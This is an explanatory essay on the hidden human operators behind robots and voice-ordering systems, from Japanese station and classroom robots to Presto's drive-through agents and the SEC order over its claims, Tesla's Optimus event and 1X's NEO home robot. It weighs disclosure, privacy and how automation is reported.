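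When asked where she had grown up, one resident of the nursing home talked for about three minutes about her experiences in the Second World War. Even the caregivers had not known some of the stories that residents told in these conversations. With so many recognition errors, the software can have captured very little of them, and it could reply only with a prepared comment. An operator could have asked what happened next and, if the resident agreed, told a caregiver.

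The second robot also covered up the signs that would bring an operator in. It spoke when the nursing-home resident fell silent, whereas in Kyoto four seconds of silence was the signal to bring in an operator. Software that combined the two methods would have to prompt the operator before filling the silence. The nursing-home trial still had an experimenter on hand. Every five minutes the robot asked whether the resident wanted to continue, and the experimenter was ready to stop the program if it mistook a refusal for a yes.

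### When the operator calls the robot

In the Expo system that Lala and colleagues published in September 2026, the operator talks through one robot and uses three buttons to prompt a second one. This reverses the usual roles, in which the robot prompts the operator.

In the team's example, the operator says that dogs are cute, and the visitor objects that they take a lot of work and need a walk every day. The operator presses the button for support. The second robot rolls forward, agrees that dogs are cute and adds that walking them is good exercise. Then it returns to its place. The language model received the transcript of the whole conversation and the type of request, but the second robot's camera and microphone were not in use.

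This arrangement avoids some of the Kyoto problems. The operator is already in the conversation, so she doesn't have to interrupt it or catch up with it. The software doesn't have to detect boredom either, because she can judge that herself while talking to the visitor. But the arrangement loses the saving in labour, since she is occupied for the full five minutes.

The operator also has to decide to press the button, and some operators may be as slow to ask a robot for help as the Kyoto pilot's operators were to offer it. Lala and colleagues do not report how often people used the buttons. They suggest that the system supports the operator's sense of being in control, but they did not formally test this.

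The support button can also mislead a visitor during a disagreement. When a second robot takes the operator's side, the visitor may think it reached that view itself, when the operator has just told it to agree. This hardly matters in a conversation about dogs, but in a shop the same button could make a sales pitch sound like independent advice. The operator also chooses only the kind of help, so she hears the robot's exact words at the same time as the visitor and can't stop a false statement beforehand.

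## An android teacher, and what people are told about the operator

Schoolchildren can meet the same robot day after day, and they may be less likely than adults to guess that a person is talking through it. Hiroshi Kobayashi's laboratory at Tokyo University of Science first developed SAYA, an android with rubber skin and a lifelike face, as a receptionist in 2004. From 2009 it taught in Japanese primary schools while an operator watched the class through cameras. *Android Robot SAYA* (Hashimoto and Kobayashi, 2014) also mentions its use as a simulated patient.

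Kobayashi was open with the press about the operator. In *Human-like robot smiles, scolds in Japan classroom*, Kageyama (2009) reported for the Associated Press that a person controlled the robot remotely, and quoted Kobayashi as saying it had "no intelligence". It is much less clear what the pupils knew.

### Lines on a screen and a converted voice

The version that Kageyama saw could do little more than call out names, say prepared phrases such as "Thank you" and order pupils to be quiet. Hashimoto (2011), in *Development of High-realistic Remote Class System using Android Robot and Field Trial*, describes a fuller system that let the operator give the lesson by remote speech. She had a microphone and two screens. One showed the class from the back of the room and from a small camera in the robot's eye. The other was a touch panel that changed the classroom slides and displayed an explanation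 of each one for her to read aloud. Software converted her voice into SAYA's.

She also tapped icons to change the robot's expression or turn its head and eyes towards a pupil. Hashimoto saw this as an advantage over a video link, where teacher and pupil can't look each other in the eye. A program handled the blinking and small head movements, so the robot kept moving while she was busy.

The operator could hear unplanned remarks and reply in her own words. Between explanations, she looked at pupils and spoke to them. Hashimoto gives no examples of unexpected questions, so it is hard to tell how well the operator dealt with them. An operator who knew little science could have read out the lesson perfectly but been unable to answer pupils' questions about it.

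The network carried the operator's commands to the robot, but when Hashimoto wrote the report, it could not yet carry pictures and sound back from the classroom. The operator presumably sat close enough to receive them by cable. In Reuters' *School tests out robot teachers* (2009), Kobayashi hoped that remote control would one day bring lessons about technology to small rural schools with few teachers. That would require the network to carry pictures and sound as well.

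### What the school trials found

In one trial, the operator supervised children who were working on their own, encouraging some and telling others to be quiet. She did this through SAYA with 14 children, and through a loudspeaker and camera with 13 others. The SAYA group reported better concentration and more enjoyment, found the problems easier and was keener to take part again. After a warning, the noise in the room fell by an average of 8.2 decibels with SAYA and 5.1 with the loudspeaker. Each average comes from only six warnings, so the true difference could plausibly be from almost nothing to about 6 decibels.

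A larger trial used a lesson about robots to compare SAYA with a loudspeaker and a video link. Afterwards, 74 children answered ten questions about the lesson, and their answers showed no significant difference between the three on any question. Hashimoto suggests that all three kinds of lesson were new to the children and interested them equally. That may be right, but the loudspeaker was presumably just as new to the children in the supervision trial, where SAYA did better.

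Hashimoto still counts the children's written comments in SAYA's favour. A human operator had been speaking throughout the lesson, but one child wrote that studying was more fun with a robot than with a human.

In the third trial, 14 fourth-graders had a lesson on electricity and 14 fifth-graders had one on pendulums. Their interest in science, robots and lessons given by robots rose on all six questions. The trial had no comparison class, so a lively human guest might have had the same effect.

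SAYA later taught a lesson on levers to two sixth-grade classes, of 23 and 22 pupils, in their science room. A human instructor controlled the robot. The lesson combined theory, experiments with lever balances and an assessment. The qualitative study covered how the class communicated, how the robot taught and what the pupils did and learned. Such a study can describe a lesson in useful detail, but it can't measure how much more or less pupils learn than they would from an ordinary teacher.

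*Educational system with the android robot SAYA and field trial* (Hashimoto, Kobayashi and Kato, 2011) also used a lesson on levers, and reports that some pupils became more interested in science classes. *Elementary science lesson delivered by robot* (Hashimoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) compared a levers lesson in Tokyo with one at a science museum in Haifa, taught by a humanoid called RoboThespian. Both robots combined preprogrammed behaviours with remote operation.

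Reuters reports that pupils at Kudan Elementary School in Tokyo were expecting a special lecturer when three men carried SAYA to the podium. Its story presents remote control as a plan for the future, although Kobayashi had told the Associated Press two months earlier that a person was already controlling the robot. Hashimoto's report describes the operator's equipment in detail, but not what the pupils knew about the operator. The pupils could see and feel that SAYA was a machine, and some at Kudan pinched and poked its face after the class. But they may have thought that the machine itself was listening to them.

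### A robot in the science room

*Can a Social Robot Help Children's Understanding of Science in Classrooms?* (Komatsubara, Shiomi and colleagues, 2014) describes five weeks with Robovie in the science room of a Japanese primary school. During breaks, the robot asked children quiz questions about their latest science lessons. It used face recognition to greet them by name, and ceiling sensors allowed it to look at each child in a group. The operator mainly replaced the speech recogniser, selecting what the children had said from a prepared list.

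The operator also stepped in when a conversation took an unexpected turn. He had prepared answers to common science questions and typed replies to others. The team could add these typed replies to the robot's behaviours after the session. The robot did not answer questions unrelated to the science lessons. One child asked it what 1 + 1 was, got no answer and protested, "You can answer that question, can't you?" Komatsubara and colleagues think this rule bored the children.

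The trial involved 114 fifth-graders in four classes. Two classes had the robot while they studied pendulums, and the other two had it while they studied human birth, so the team could compare each child's test scores with and without it. Scores averaged 7.65 with the robot and 7.52 without it, which is not a significant difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −0.4 to 0.6 points, and scores typically varied by about 2 points between children, so a large effect on the average is unlikely.

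However, 46 of the children never listened to a quiz, and the other 68 heard an average of 2.7 each, so the result is better evidence of the effect of putting a robot in the room than of what a child learns from its quizzes. In the final test, three children who had taken part mentioned functions of amniotic fluid that they had learned only from the robot. In *Can a Social Robot Stimulate Science Curiosity in Classrooms?*, Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues (2015) tried a similar Robovie whose operator could answer any science question. It did not raise curiosity about science in the class as a whole.

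One girl talked to the robot in every break and heard 11 quizzes. She showed it her textbook, asked for more questions and came to greet it after the school's farewell party. Komatsubara and colleagues suggest that her interest had grown into something like friendship. They do not report whether she or the other children knew that a man was listening.

### A classmate with three operators

In *Encouraging classroom activities for children using avatar robots*, Kawata, Maeda and colleagues (2025) say they did not tell the children about the operators. For nine days in July 2022, a small Sota robot joined a class of 32 fifth-graders for lessons and breaks. Three women with no expertise in education took turns speaking through it from university laboratories. A voice changer gave all three a similar, childlike voice. The children's guardians had given written consent to the study.

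During breaks, the robot asked the children about school life, their friendships and how well they understood the lessons. The operators noted what the children did and said in a shared online file, which each operator read before her shift so that the robot would behave consistently. If a child told the robot about a quarrel with a friend, three adults might have learned of it, although the team instructed the operators to protect the children's privacy.

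The class with the robot found it easier to present answers to problems with a clear solution. Its average rating rose from 5.8 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale, while the average in two classes without the robot fell from 5.9 to 5.6. The class with the robot also found it easier to speak in small groups, but that result (p = 0.044) would not have passed the stricter test the team applied to some other questions. Only one class had the robot, and those children had already met it in an earlier trial, so something else about the class could explain the changes.

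Some children admired the way the robot reacted to people, and one wanted to learn from it how to say "thank you" better. They didn't know that the manners they admired came from the three women operating it. These children took the robot as a model, although Kageyama quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey as saying that a robot cannot be an inspirational role model in the way a teacher can.

After the trial, the class had a lesson on morals in which they discussed how to interact with the robot. Kawata and colleagues do not mention anyone explaining then who had been speaking through the robot, though the lesson would have been a good time to do so.

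### The station's undisclosed operator

The station researchers also did not tell visitors about their operator. In their journal article, Shiomi and colleagues ask whether visitors would have behaved differently if the team had "confessed the operator's existence". Posters in the station said that the team was recording video and sound, but the team did not tell passengers that a person might be listening at that moment.

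Shiomi and colleagues thought that disclosure would not have changed the conversations dramatically. They based this on a finding by Yamaoka and colleagues that two-thirds of participants felt they were dealing with the robot itself, even if they had heard about an operator. They added that visitors must know about the operator when a service closely involves privacy, for example by using personal information.

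Yamaoka and colleagues had a practical reason for their experiment. Researchers who use the Wizard of Oz method in a laboratory often tell participants that the robot works by itself, but in a station or museum they can't get consent for this deception from everyone who passes. If people behaved the same way whether or not they believed the robot worked by itself, researchers could leave out the false explanation and still apply their results to autonomous robots.

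### An experiment with an invented operator

In the experiment, 77 university students each met a Robovie robot. First, 42 of them watched a video in which an operator controlled the robot from a keyboard, and the other 35 watched one that explained how a program controlled it. The program controlled the robot for both groups, without an operator.

A motion-capture system tracked the student and the robot. Robovie made eye contact, kept a suitable distance and moved to avoid the student's hand. If the student left it alone for five seconds, it tried to touch the student's hand. After three minutes, the students rated the robot. An experimenter then pretended the next part was running late and suggested that the students pass the time with the robot. The team measured how long they kept interacting with it, up to 20 minutes, and then asked whether they had felt they were dealing with the robot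 or with a person behind it. Finally, the team explained both deceptions.

| What the video showed | Felt they were dealing with the robot | Felt there was a person behind it, or were undecided |
|---|---|---|
| An operator controls the robot | 29 | 13 |
| A program controls the robot | 25 | 10 |

The last column overstates how many students sensed a person, because it includes those who chose the exact middle of the scale. The team put them there to make the groups less unequal. Ten students are in this column although their video had shown a program, and three of them thought that the person behind the robot was an operator. Hiding an operator may therefore not stop people from suspecting one.

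The false story about an operator didn't reduce most students' enjoyment. Those who felt they were dealing with the robot enjoyed it about as much whichever video they had seen. Across all students, though, those who had seen the operator video rated the robot as less intelligent.

This gives some support to the station team's expectation that passengers would have behaved much the same. But the students had come to a laboratory for an experiment, and their encounters relied on eye contact and touch, while the station robot also had to hold a conversation. Yamaoka and colleagues predicted that exchanges using only words would give results closer to those of an earlier study of a computer word game. In that study, people who thought they were playing against a person had more fun and played longer. Telling people about the operator might therefore make some conversations more enjoyable.

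The experiment does not justify hiding an operator. The students who heard about one did so at the start, so the results don't show how people feel when they find out later that someone was listening. The team also measured only enjoyment, not whether the students would have told the robot anything private. If most people enjoy a robot just as much when they know about its operator, telling them does little harm, so the finding supports disclosure more than secrecy.

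It also suggests that a single notice may not be enough. Most of the students who had heard about an operator still felt they were dealing with the robot. Someone who has read that a person may be listening could forget it a few minutes later and talk as if alone with a machine.

### Two false beliefs

People who don't know about an operator may believe that the machine understands them and that no person is listening. Either belief can be false while the other is true. A robot without an operator can seem to understand more than it does, even though nobody is listening. A visitor who knows that staff monitor the conversation may still think the robot works out its answers by itself.

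People who believe that the machine understands can trust it too much. The station robot was right far more often with an operator on call than without one. A commuter who got good directions on one visit could not know that the robot might be working alone on the next. Schools could make a similar mistake if they saw SAYA answer questions and concluded that software was nearly ready to teach.

The same risk exists in research. In the 2012 review, Riek found that 72.2% of the Wizard of Oz experiments used the hidden operator for language and 48.1% for nonverbal processing. Participants in such experiments are therefore most likely to get a false impression of how well a robot handles language. Riek assessed the experiments against criteria from several earlier works, including a 1991 one by Fraser and Gilbert, and proposed new reporting guidelines. Reporting what the operator did makes readers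 less likely to credit the robot for it.

The belief that a machine understands can also encourage attachment. The robot in the science room was responsive to the girl partly because a man was listening to her. Children can also become fond of robots that have no operator, and this girl seems to have enjoyed herself and learned some science. But she may have been attached to the robot and its operator together, which the school could not keep once the research team left.

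When people believe that no human is listening, the main risk is to their privacy. They might tell a machine about an illness or a family argument that they wouldn't want a stranger to hear about. A notice about recording doesn't fully correct this belief, because people may assume that nobody will play the recording. The children in Kawata's study had even less reason to be careful, since the robot behaved like a classmate.

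This belief also hides the operator's work. Visitors can't thank an operator they don't know about, and the robot's owner can present the operator's skill as the robot's. The work may also be unpleasant. Some researchers have noticed that secretly controlling a robot in awkward or confrontational experiments can have a bad effect on the operator. Ethics committees generally consider the risks to participants but not the effects on the researchers.

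### The case for saying nothing

There are good reasons not to mention an operator in some situations. Passengers at the station mostly asked for directions, and bystanders could hear them anyway. Having an operator more than doubled passengers' chance of getting a correct answer. Someone with a bus to catch may not want an explanation of how the robot works, and the explanation could mislead them. A passenger told about the operator might expect help with booking a ticket or calling a doctor, when the operator can only choose from a list of directions.

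Researchers who want to know how people will treat a future autonomous robot may also need to hide the operator who simulates it. Yamaoka's students changed their opinion of the robot's intelligence when they heard about an operator. Researchers can limit the harm by explaining the deception afterwards, as Yamaoka and colleagues did.

Some people may also prefer the illusion. Among the students who sensed a person behind the robot, those who had seen the video about a program had more fun. Disclosure would have made the experience less enjoyable for them, though only a few minutes' entertainment was at stake.

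Better service is a reason to employ an operator, but not to hide her. The station operator could have chosen the same directions if a sign beside the robot had told people about her. The students in Kawahara's pilot could see when the operator was talking, and they still rated the shared operator above software alone. People can also enjoy a performance while knowing how it works, as they do at a puppet show.

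The argument from low stakes is reasonable for a question about the bus stop, but the robot's owner can't control what people say. A man who asks the way to a clinic may mention why he needs it. The station team's rule of informing people when privacy is at stake is hard to apply because the team would have to know in advance what visitors will talk about.

Telling people about the operator afterwards is often difficult in public places, but it would have been fairly easy at the station. The team could have told visitors once they had handed in their questionnaires, without affecting the ratings. Kawata and colleagues had an even better opportunity, because they worked with the same class for nine days.

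The guardians' consent does not fully solve the problem in schools. A parent can agree to a study on a child's behalf, but the child still decides what to tell the robot, and to do that needs to know who is listening.

In *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, Riek and Howard (2014) argue that people should have the same rights and protections with robots that they ordinarily have with other people. Someone speaking to a clerk at an information desk can usually see who is listening. To give a robot's visitors similar protection, the owner would have to tell them about the operator, unless there were a strong reason to delay telling them.

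A sentence such as "A person may be listening and choosing what this robot says" could correct both false beliefs. It would fit on the station's recording posters, and a teacher could say it to a class. In a long conversation, the operator could also repeat it through the robot, for instance when a child begins to talk about a quarrel with a friend.

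## Drive-through ordering with hidden human agents

By November 2023, customers at more than 400 American fast-food restaurants could give their drive-through orders to a program called Presto Voice. Presto Automation, which sold it, used much the same arrangement as the Japanese robots, but without a robot body. An automated voice spoke to the customer, while human operators, whom the company called agents, did much of the work from places such as the Philippines and India.

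The fullest account of these agents is *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. The SEC found that Presto had misled investors, and Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### What the agents did

Presto began installing its own speech technology in restaurants in September 2022. In that version, an order went through four steps:

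1. The customer spoke, and a speech recogniser turned the words into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of an agent, often on the other side of the world.
3. The agent entered the order into the restaurant's ordering system.
4. Software turned a confirmation of the order into speech for the customer to hear.

In Presto's system, the software recognized the customer's speech and a human agent worked out what the customer wanted, which reversed the usual roles of the mall robot and its operator. A driver might say, "Two number threes, no, make one of them a four", and the agent had to turn that into items on a bill. The software could not complete any order without an agent.

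In June 2023, Presto began testing a version that could complete some orders without a human agent, but agents still entered about 70% of that version's orders until at least December. Most restaurants with Presto's own technology kept the original version during that time, so agents entered every order there.

Presto's largest customer used a different system, which ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. This customer was probably the burger chain Checkers, which told Restaurant Dive that Presto had been reselling Hi Auto's system. Presto's executives knew that people supported that system too, but the SEC found that the company did not know in detail how much they did. In a one-page description of its service, Hi Auto (2024) listed "human oversight" alongside speech recognition.

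### How the agents disappeared from the figures

Presto's public claims changed several times in two years, and most of them gave a wrong idea of how much people were doing.

| Date | What Presto claimed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to January 2023 | "Automated order completion" of 95% to 99% at its largest customer | Hi Auto's technology took the orders, and the rate counted only help from restaurant staff |
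| October 2022 to May 2023 | Presto Voice eliminates human order taking | Agents entered every order on Presto's own system |
| August 2023 | Over 95% of orders need no human intervention | Agents entered every order at most restaurants with Presto's own system |
| 17 November 2023 | Agents help with over 70% of orders | This was true only of the few restaurants testing the newer version |
| By December 2023 | Up to 95% of orders need no help from restaurant staff | The average for Presto's own system was 85% |
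| 14 December 2023 | Agents help with every order at most restaurants with Presto's own system | This was accurate |

Gizmodo quoted two versions of Presto's 95% claim. In August, Presto said that Presto Voice took the orders "without any human intervention", but four months later it changed this to "without any restaurant staff intervention". The new wording was more accurate, because the measure had never counted help from the agents. But someone who read only the later claim could easily assume that no human had helped. Presto also replaced "consistently" and "over 95%" with "up to 95%", which would be true if a single restaurant had reached that figure.

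Suppose a restaurant using the original version took 100 orders and matched Presto's average. Agents would have entered all 100, and restaurant staff would have helped with about 15. Presto would have reported a "non-intervention rate" of 85%, even though the software completed no orders by itself.

A restaurant manager can still use the rate to see how often a cook has to stop and put on a headset. The rate is much less useful to an investor, because Presto Automation had to pay the agents and would need more of them as it added restaurants. In its *Form 10-Q* for the last quarter of 2023, the company listed the number of agents it needed among the risks to its business.

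In October 2022, one Presto executive advised colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers, because the term implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that the company was advertising 95% accuracy to investors when the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns, but Presto did not correct its claims until after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

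Presto also gave investors a more direct figure that November. Chief executive Xavier Casanova said the AI took less than 30% of orders autonomously and the company was aiming for 50% by the middle of 2024, according to Insider Monkey's *Presto Automation, Inc. (NASDAQ:PRST) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). This was a better measure because it left nobody out, but it still described only the restaurants testing the newer version, as Presto made clear three weeks later.

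### An order to protect investors

In an order issued on 14 January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors about whose technology it was using, as well as about human involvement. From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's technology, while Presto called it "our technology" in its filings. One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC considered this inadequate.

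During this period, Presto raised about $49.8 million in September 2022, when it went public by merging with a listed shell company, and another $9.5 million in May 2023. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the case as the SEC's first action over "AI-washing", or misrepresenting AI, against a company created by such a merger.

The SEC found that Presto had broken a rule against misleading statements in the sale of securities. Proving a violation of that rule requires showing only negligence. The SEC also found that Presto had broken rules on company reports, partly because nobody there was formally responsible for making sure its filings were accurate. The cease-and-desist order required Presto to stop these violations and not repeat them.

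The SEC imposed no civil penalty, a decision it attributed in its summary of the case to Presto's cooperation and remedial efforts (SEC, 2025). The order shows that the Commission also considered the company's financial condition, which was poor. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares the previous August. A week before the order, Presto announced through GlobeNewswire that it was selling its assets to an investor group led by Remus Capital, and the business continued as Presto Phoenix. The old company's creditors and the shareholders it had misled would probably have borne the cost of a fine.

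The SEC's order against Presto protects investors. To show that the company's false statements mattered, the SEC cited a stock analyst who had not known how many drive-through orders involved people. The SEC did not consider whether Presto should have told drive-through customers about the human agents.

### What diners were owed

In a 2023 filing, Presto said it had integrated the human element so well that diners were unaware of it, and presented this as an advantage. A sign at a Del Taco in Riverside, California, invited customers to "order as you normally would" with the Presto assistant.

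Diners had less reason to object than the Japanese schoolchildren who talked about their friendships through a robot. Diners expect a worker to know what they order, and the agents helped get the order right. But a passenger who mentioned a medical condition to justify a special request would not have expected those words to appear on a screen in another country.

Hiding the agents also misled diners about who was doing the work. Someone worried about automation might have thought a machine had replaced the person at the speaker, when a worker overseas was entering the order. Diners could reasonably care about either change, but they needed to know which had happened.

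There may also be a practical reason to tell customers that a person is listening. *Conversational AI Agents in Drive-Thrus*, by de Jong, Min and Lai of Google, describes a Google ordering system that two American chains were testing. Restaurant workers listened to every order through headsets and could step in at any time. The screen let customers know that they could ask for a worker, but not that one was already listening. De Jong and colleagues suggest that some customers may have left out changes to their food because they doubted the software could handle them, and that others may have tested it by ordering things the restaurant didn't sell.

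If so, someone who wanted a burger without onions might have kept quiet even though a person was there to hear the request. The researchers did not test whether telling customers about the person would help. They visited three restaurants and interviewed 47 customers, favouring those who had trouble ordering, so they can't show how common this behaviour was.

Presto should at least have shown diners a line on the ordering screen, such as "A worker elsewhere may read and enter your order", and given them an easy way to reach someone in the restaurant. The stakes were usually low, but both steps would have been easy to take. The notice would also have made it harder to mislead investors, who could have read it at the drive-through.

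### Checking every order or waiting for a call

Unlike the station operator, who listened only when called, an agent who sees every order can catch errors the software misses. If a driver changed her mind halfway through an order, Presto's original agents could enter her final choice without the software having to detect a problem first.

The agents were less able to catch mishearings because they worked from the speech recogniser's text. If a driver said "no mayo" and the text read "more mayo", the order would look normal to the agent. The driver might notice the mistake when the voice confirmed the order. The workers in the Google trial heard the driver's own voice, but they were also taking payments and putting orders together, so they could still miss a mistake.

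Having remote agents check everything is expensive, and Presto came to see it as an obstacle to improving the software. Gee Lefevre, who became chief executive in February 2024, argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that agents stepped in too often and kept the software from learning to handle unusual orders. A new version, Pure AI, worked without them and could pass an order to a restaurant worker if it got stuck. Presto warned the restaurants testing Pure AI that it would probably do worse at first.

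Lefevre had a point, since an agent who steps in early prevents anyone from seeing whether the software would have got the order right. But the software could learn without diners receiving the wrong food. It could prepare its own version of each order without sending it to the kitchen, and developers could compare that version with what the agent entered. This would still mean paying the agents, and their cost was presumably another reason for removing them. Lefevre said Pure AI's efficiency was "significantly higher" than that of the version with agents, but declined to give figures.

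A voice ordering system can make many mistakes even if human agents rarely intervene. For Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), shoppers posing as ordinary customers made 40 visits to each of three chains with voice ordering in January 2025 and asked for a change to an item each time.

| Chain | Visits on which an employee stepped in | Orders that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% |
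| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% |

At Bojangles, an employee stepped in on one of the 40 visits, but nine orders were wrong, so at least eight wrong orders went through without any help that the shopper noticed. Some of those mistakes may have happened in the kitchen, and with only 40 visits per chain, the difference in accuracy between Bojangles and Taco Bell could be due to chance. Frequent help did not guarantee a correct order either, since Wendy's had many interventions and many errors. The results still show why a low intervention rate is poor evidence of reliability. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* used the 3% intervention rate to suggest that Hi Auto's system at Bojangles was more mature than the others, but left out its accuracy.

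Shoppers can also count only the help they hear. If a shopper had used Presto's original version, an agent could have entered the whole order and the shopper would have recorded that the AI completed it alone. Shoppers would also miss any silent help behind the Bojangles system.

Letting customers call for help solves a different problem, that of errors they notice but cannot get the AI to correct. In *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026), Alex Susskind, a professor at Cornell University, recalls ordering one pizza, half pepperoni and half plain, from an AI telephone assistant. It kept treating the order as two pizzas, however often he corrected it. He noticed the error immediately but had no easy way to reach a person who could take over, so he drove to the restaurant.

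### Drive-through voices in 2026

Voice ordering had become more accurate by the summer of 2026. For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants reported to use it. They received the correct order on 90.8% of visits, compared with 82.5% at restaurants with voice ordering in 2025. The figure in the main 2026 study of 13 chains was 89.3%. The 90.8% appears to include 28 visits on which the AI took no part of the order, so it doesn't measure the software alone.

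The AI took at least part of the order on 92 visits and completed 77 of those orders, or 84% of the orders it started and 64% of all visits. Employees took over or helped with the remaining 16% of the orders it started, compared with interventions on 22% of visits in the January 2025 study. The mix of chains had changed, though, and Bojangles had lowered the earlier figure. Nearly three in ten shoppers in 2026 still had to repeat part of their order.

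The chains and their suppliers publish figures that are harder to interpret. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the chain's system takes 1.1 million orders a month, and that the number needing help from the crew has halved since January. Like Presto's non-intervention rate, this figure counts only help from restaurant staff, so it doesn't show whether off-site workers also helped. Hi Auto (2025) advertises "completion" of more than 93% and accuracy of 96% across nearly 1,000 restaurants. A buyer would have to ask whether "completion" includes orders that an off-site worker corrected to know how much the software does alone.

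Presto has become more open about how it uses human agents. In May 2026, its website offered four versions of the service: "Supervised AI", in which agents watch constantly; "Unsupervised AI", in which they help if something goes wrong; "Agent-led", in which they enter the orders; and "Pure AI", which uses no agents. The website also lists non-intervention and automation as separate rates, although Presto's filings used similar terms interchangeably until January 2023. Restaurant owners can now see what human help each version includes, but diners at the speaker can't tell which version the owner has bought.

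The largest chains differ on whether to automate drive-through ordering. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that more than 890 Taco Bell drive-throughs use AI voice ordering. Chick-fil-A plans to keep people taking orders because it values the personal contact. In 2024, McDonald's ended a test with IBM that had run in more than 100 restaurants. It is now testing another system, Archy, which it says is more than 90% accurate.

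Archy belongs to a larger system that McDonald's will start introducing across the United States in 2027. According to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026), this system also weighs bags before they leave the window. That could catch a missing burger without a person checking every order. But if the scales compare the bag with the recorded order, they will not catch an order that was misheard and then packed as recorded.

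## Humanoid robots with remote operators, at a public show and in the home

At a Tesla event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, humanoid robots called Optimus served drinks to guests, chatted with them and played rock-paper-scissors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd that the robots would walk among them, but did not mention operators. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots had walked by themselves, while employees elsewhere had overseen many of their interactions with guests. The report left unclear how much of the pouring and waving people had controlled, but people probably did most of the talking, because in guests' videos the robots had different voices and replied immediately in a noisy crowd.

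Some guests found out about the operators by asking, but the answer they got depended on which operator replied. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it that day. In another video, a guest asked how much of the robot was AI, and it replied that it couldn't disclose this.

A misunderstanding at a party does little harm to the guests, but it matters more to people who watched the videos and tried to judge how soon they could buy such a robot. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, noted that Musk planned to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026. By October 2026, the target for customer deliveries was late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Musk named the robot's hands, which need to be good for tending bar, as a reason for the delay, along with durability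 and AI.

Other companies now rent out robots for such events. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* describes a Chinese service, Sharebot, that supplies a humanoid and a human operator from about $517 a day. Sharebot took more than 5,500 orders in its first three months, for events such as company galas and shop promotions.

### Booking an operator for the laundry

1X, a California robotics company, is selling NEO, a humanoid robot with remote operators, for use in the home. NEO is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised that it would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert.

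The owner chooses the chore and the time in an app. The Expert then puts on a virtual-reality headset at that time, connects to the robot, sees through its cameras and does the chore with its hands. The session also becomes a training example for NEO's software, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in a Russian technology magazine. NEO's owner decides in advance that the robot will need help, whereas the software of the robot at the station signalled for help when a conversation went wrong.

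1X writes on its product page, *NEO*, that an operator, whom it calls an Expert, can "remotely supervise" the robot's actions. In the best-known test, the operator did more than supervise. When a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with NEO in 2025, the robot loaded forks into a dishwasher, folded a sweater and fetched water from the fridge, all under an operator's control. 1X was open about this, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told buyers that operators would do much of the work at first.

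Owners can also operate NEO themselves from anywhere, with the app and a headset. 1X lists this as a convenience. One member of a household could also use it to look around the home while another is there, with no company employee involved.

### What the safeguards cover

1X has announced safeguards for Expert sessions. The operator can connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time. Owners can have people blurred in the operator's view and mark rooms as no-go zones. A ring on the robot's head lights up during a session.

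These measures protect the owner better than anyone else in the house. A babysitter hasn't seen the app and may not know what the light means. According to the product page, NEO's rings also show its battery level and attention, among other things, so a lit ring is a poor warning that a stranger is watching. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sets out the principle that people who share a space with an autonomous robot should be able to make informed decisions about their privacy. NEO has a speaker, so it could announce when an operator connects and leaves.

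Blurring has limits too. Software has to find the people in the picture before it can blur them, and blurring people does not hide private objects, such as a bank statement on a table. It may also make the operator's job harder, because she could see that a child was nearby but not where the child was looking.

It is unclear whether an Expert can hear the household or speak to it. NEO has four microphones and a speaker, but 1X's product page doesn't state whether operators use them. During the Journal's test, a voice said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes this from the newspaper's video but doesn't specify whether the voice came through the robot. Owners need to know, because blurring people on video doesn't keep what they say private.

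### How much NEO does alone, and who keeps the recordings

1X planned to deliver the first NEOs to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The company said the first year's production sold out within five days, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*.

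Buyers had little information about how often they would need an Expert. In October 2025, Børnich hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot" in 2026. But OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, a brief on the planned launch, noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggested that any task longer than about 30 seconds was probably too much for NEO. If 1X publishes a percentage for NEO's autonomy, it will need to state whether chores done by Experts count, because Presto's figures left out its agents.

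When orders opened, the terms gave equally little detail about recorded data. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) required buyers to consent to the company's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covered matters such as payment details, cookies and job applications but did not mention video from a robot. The policy also stated that 1X does not knowingly collect personal information from children, a claim that is plausible for a website but hard to maintain for a robot with a camera in a family's home.

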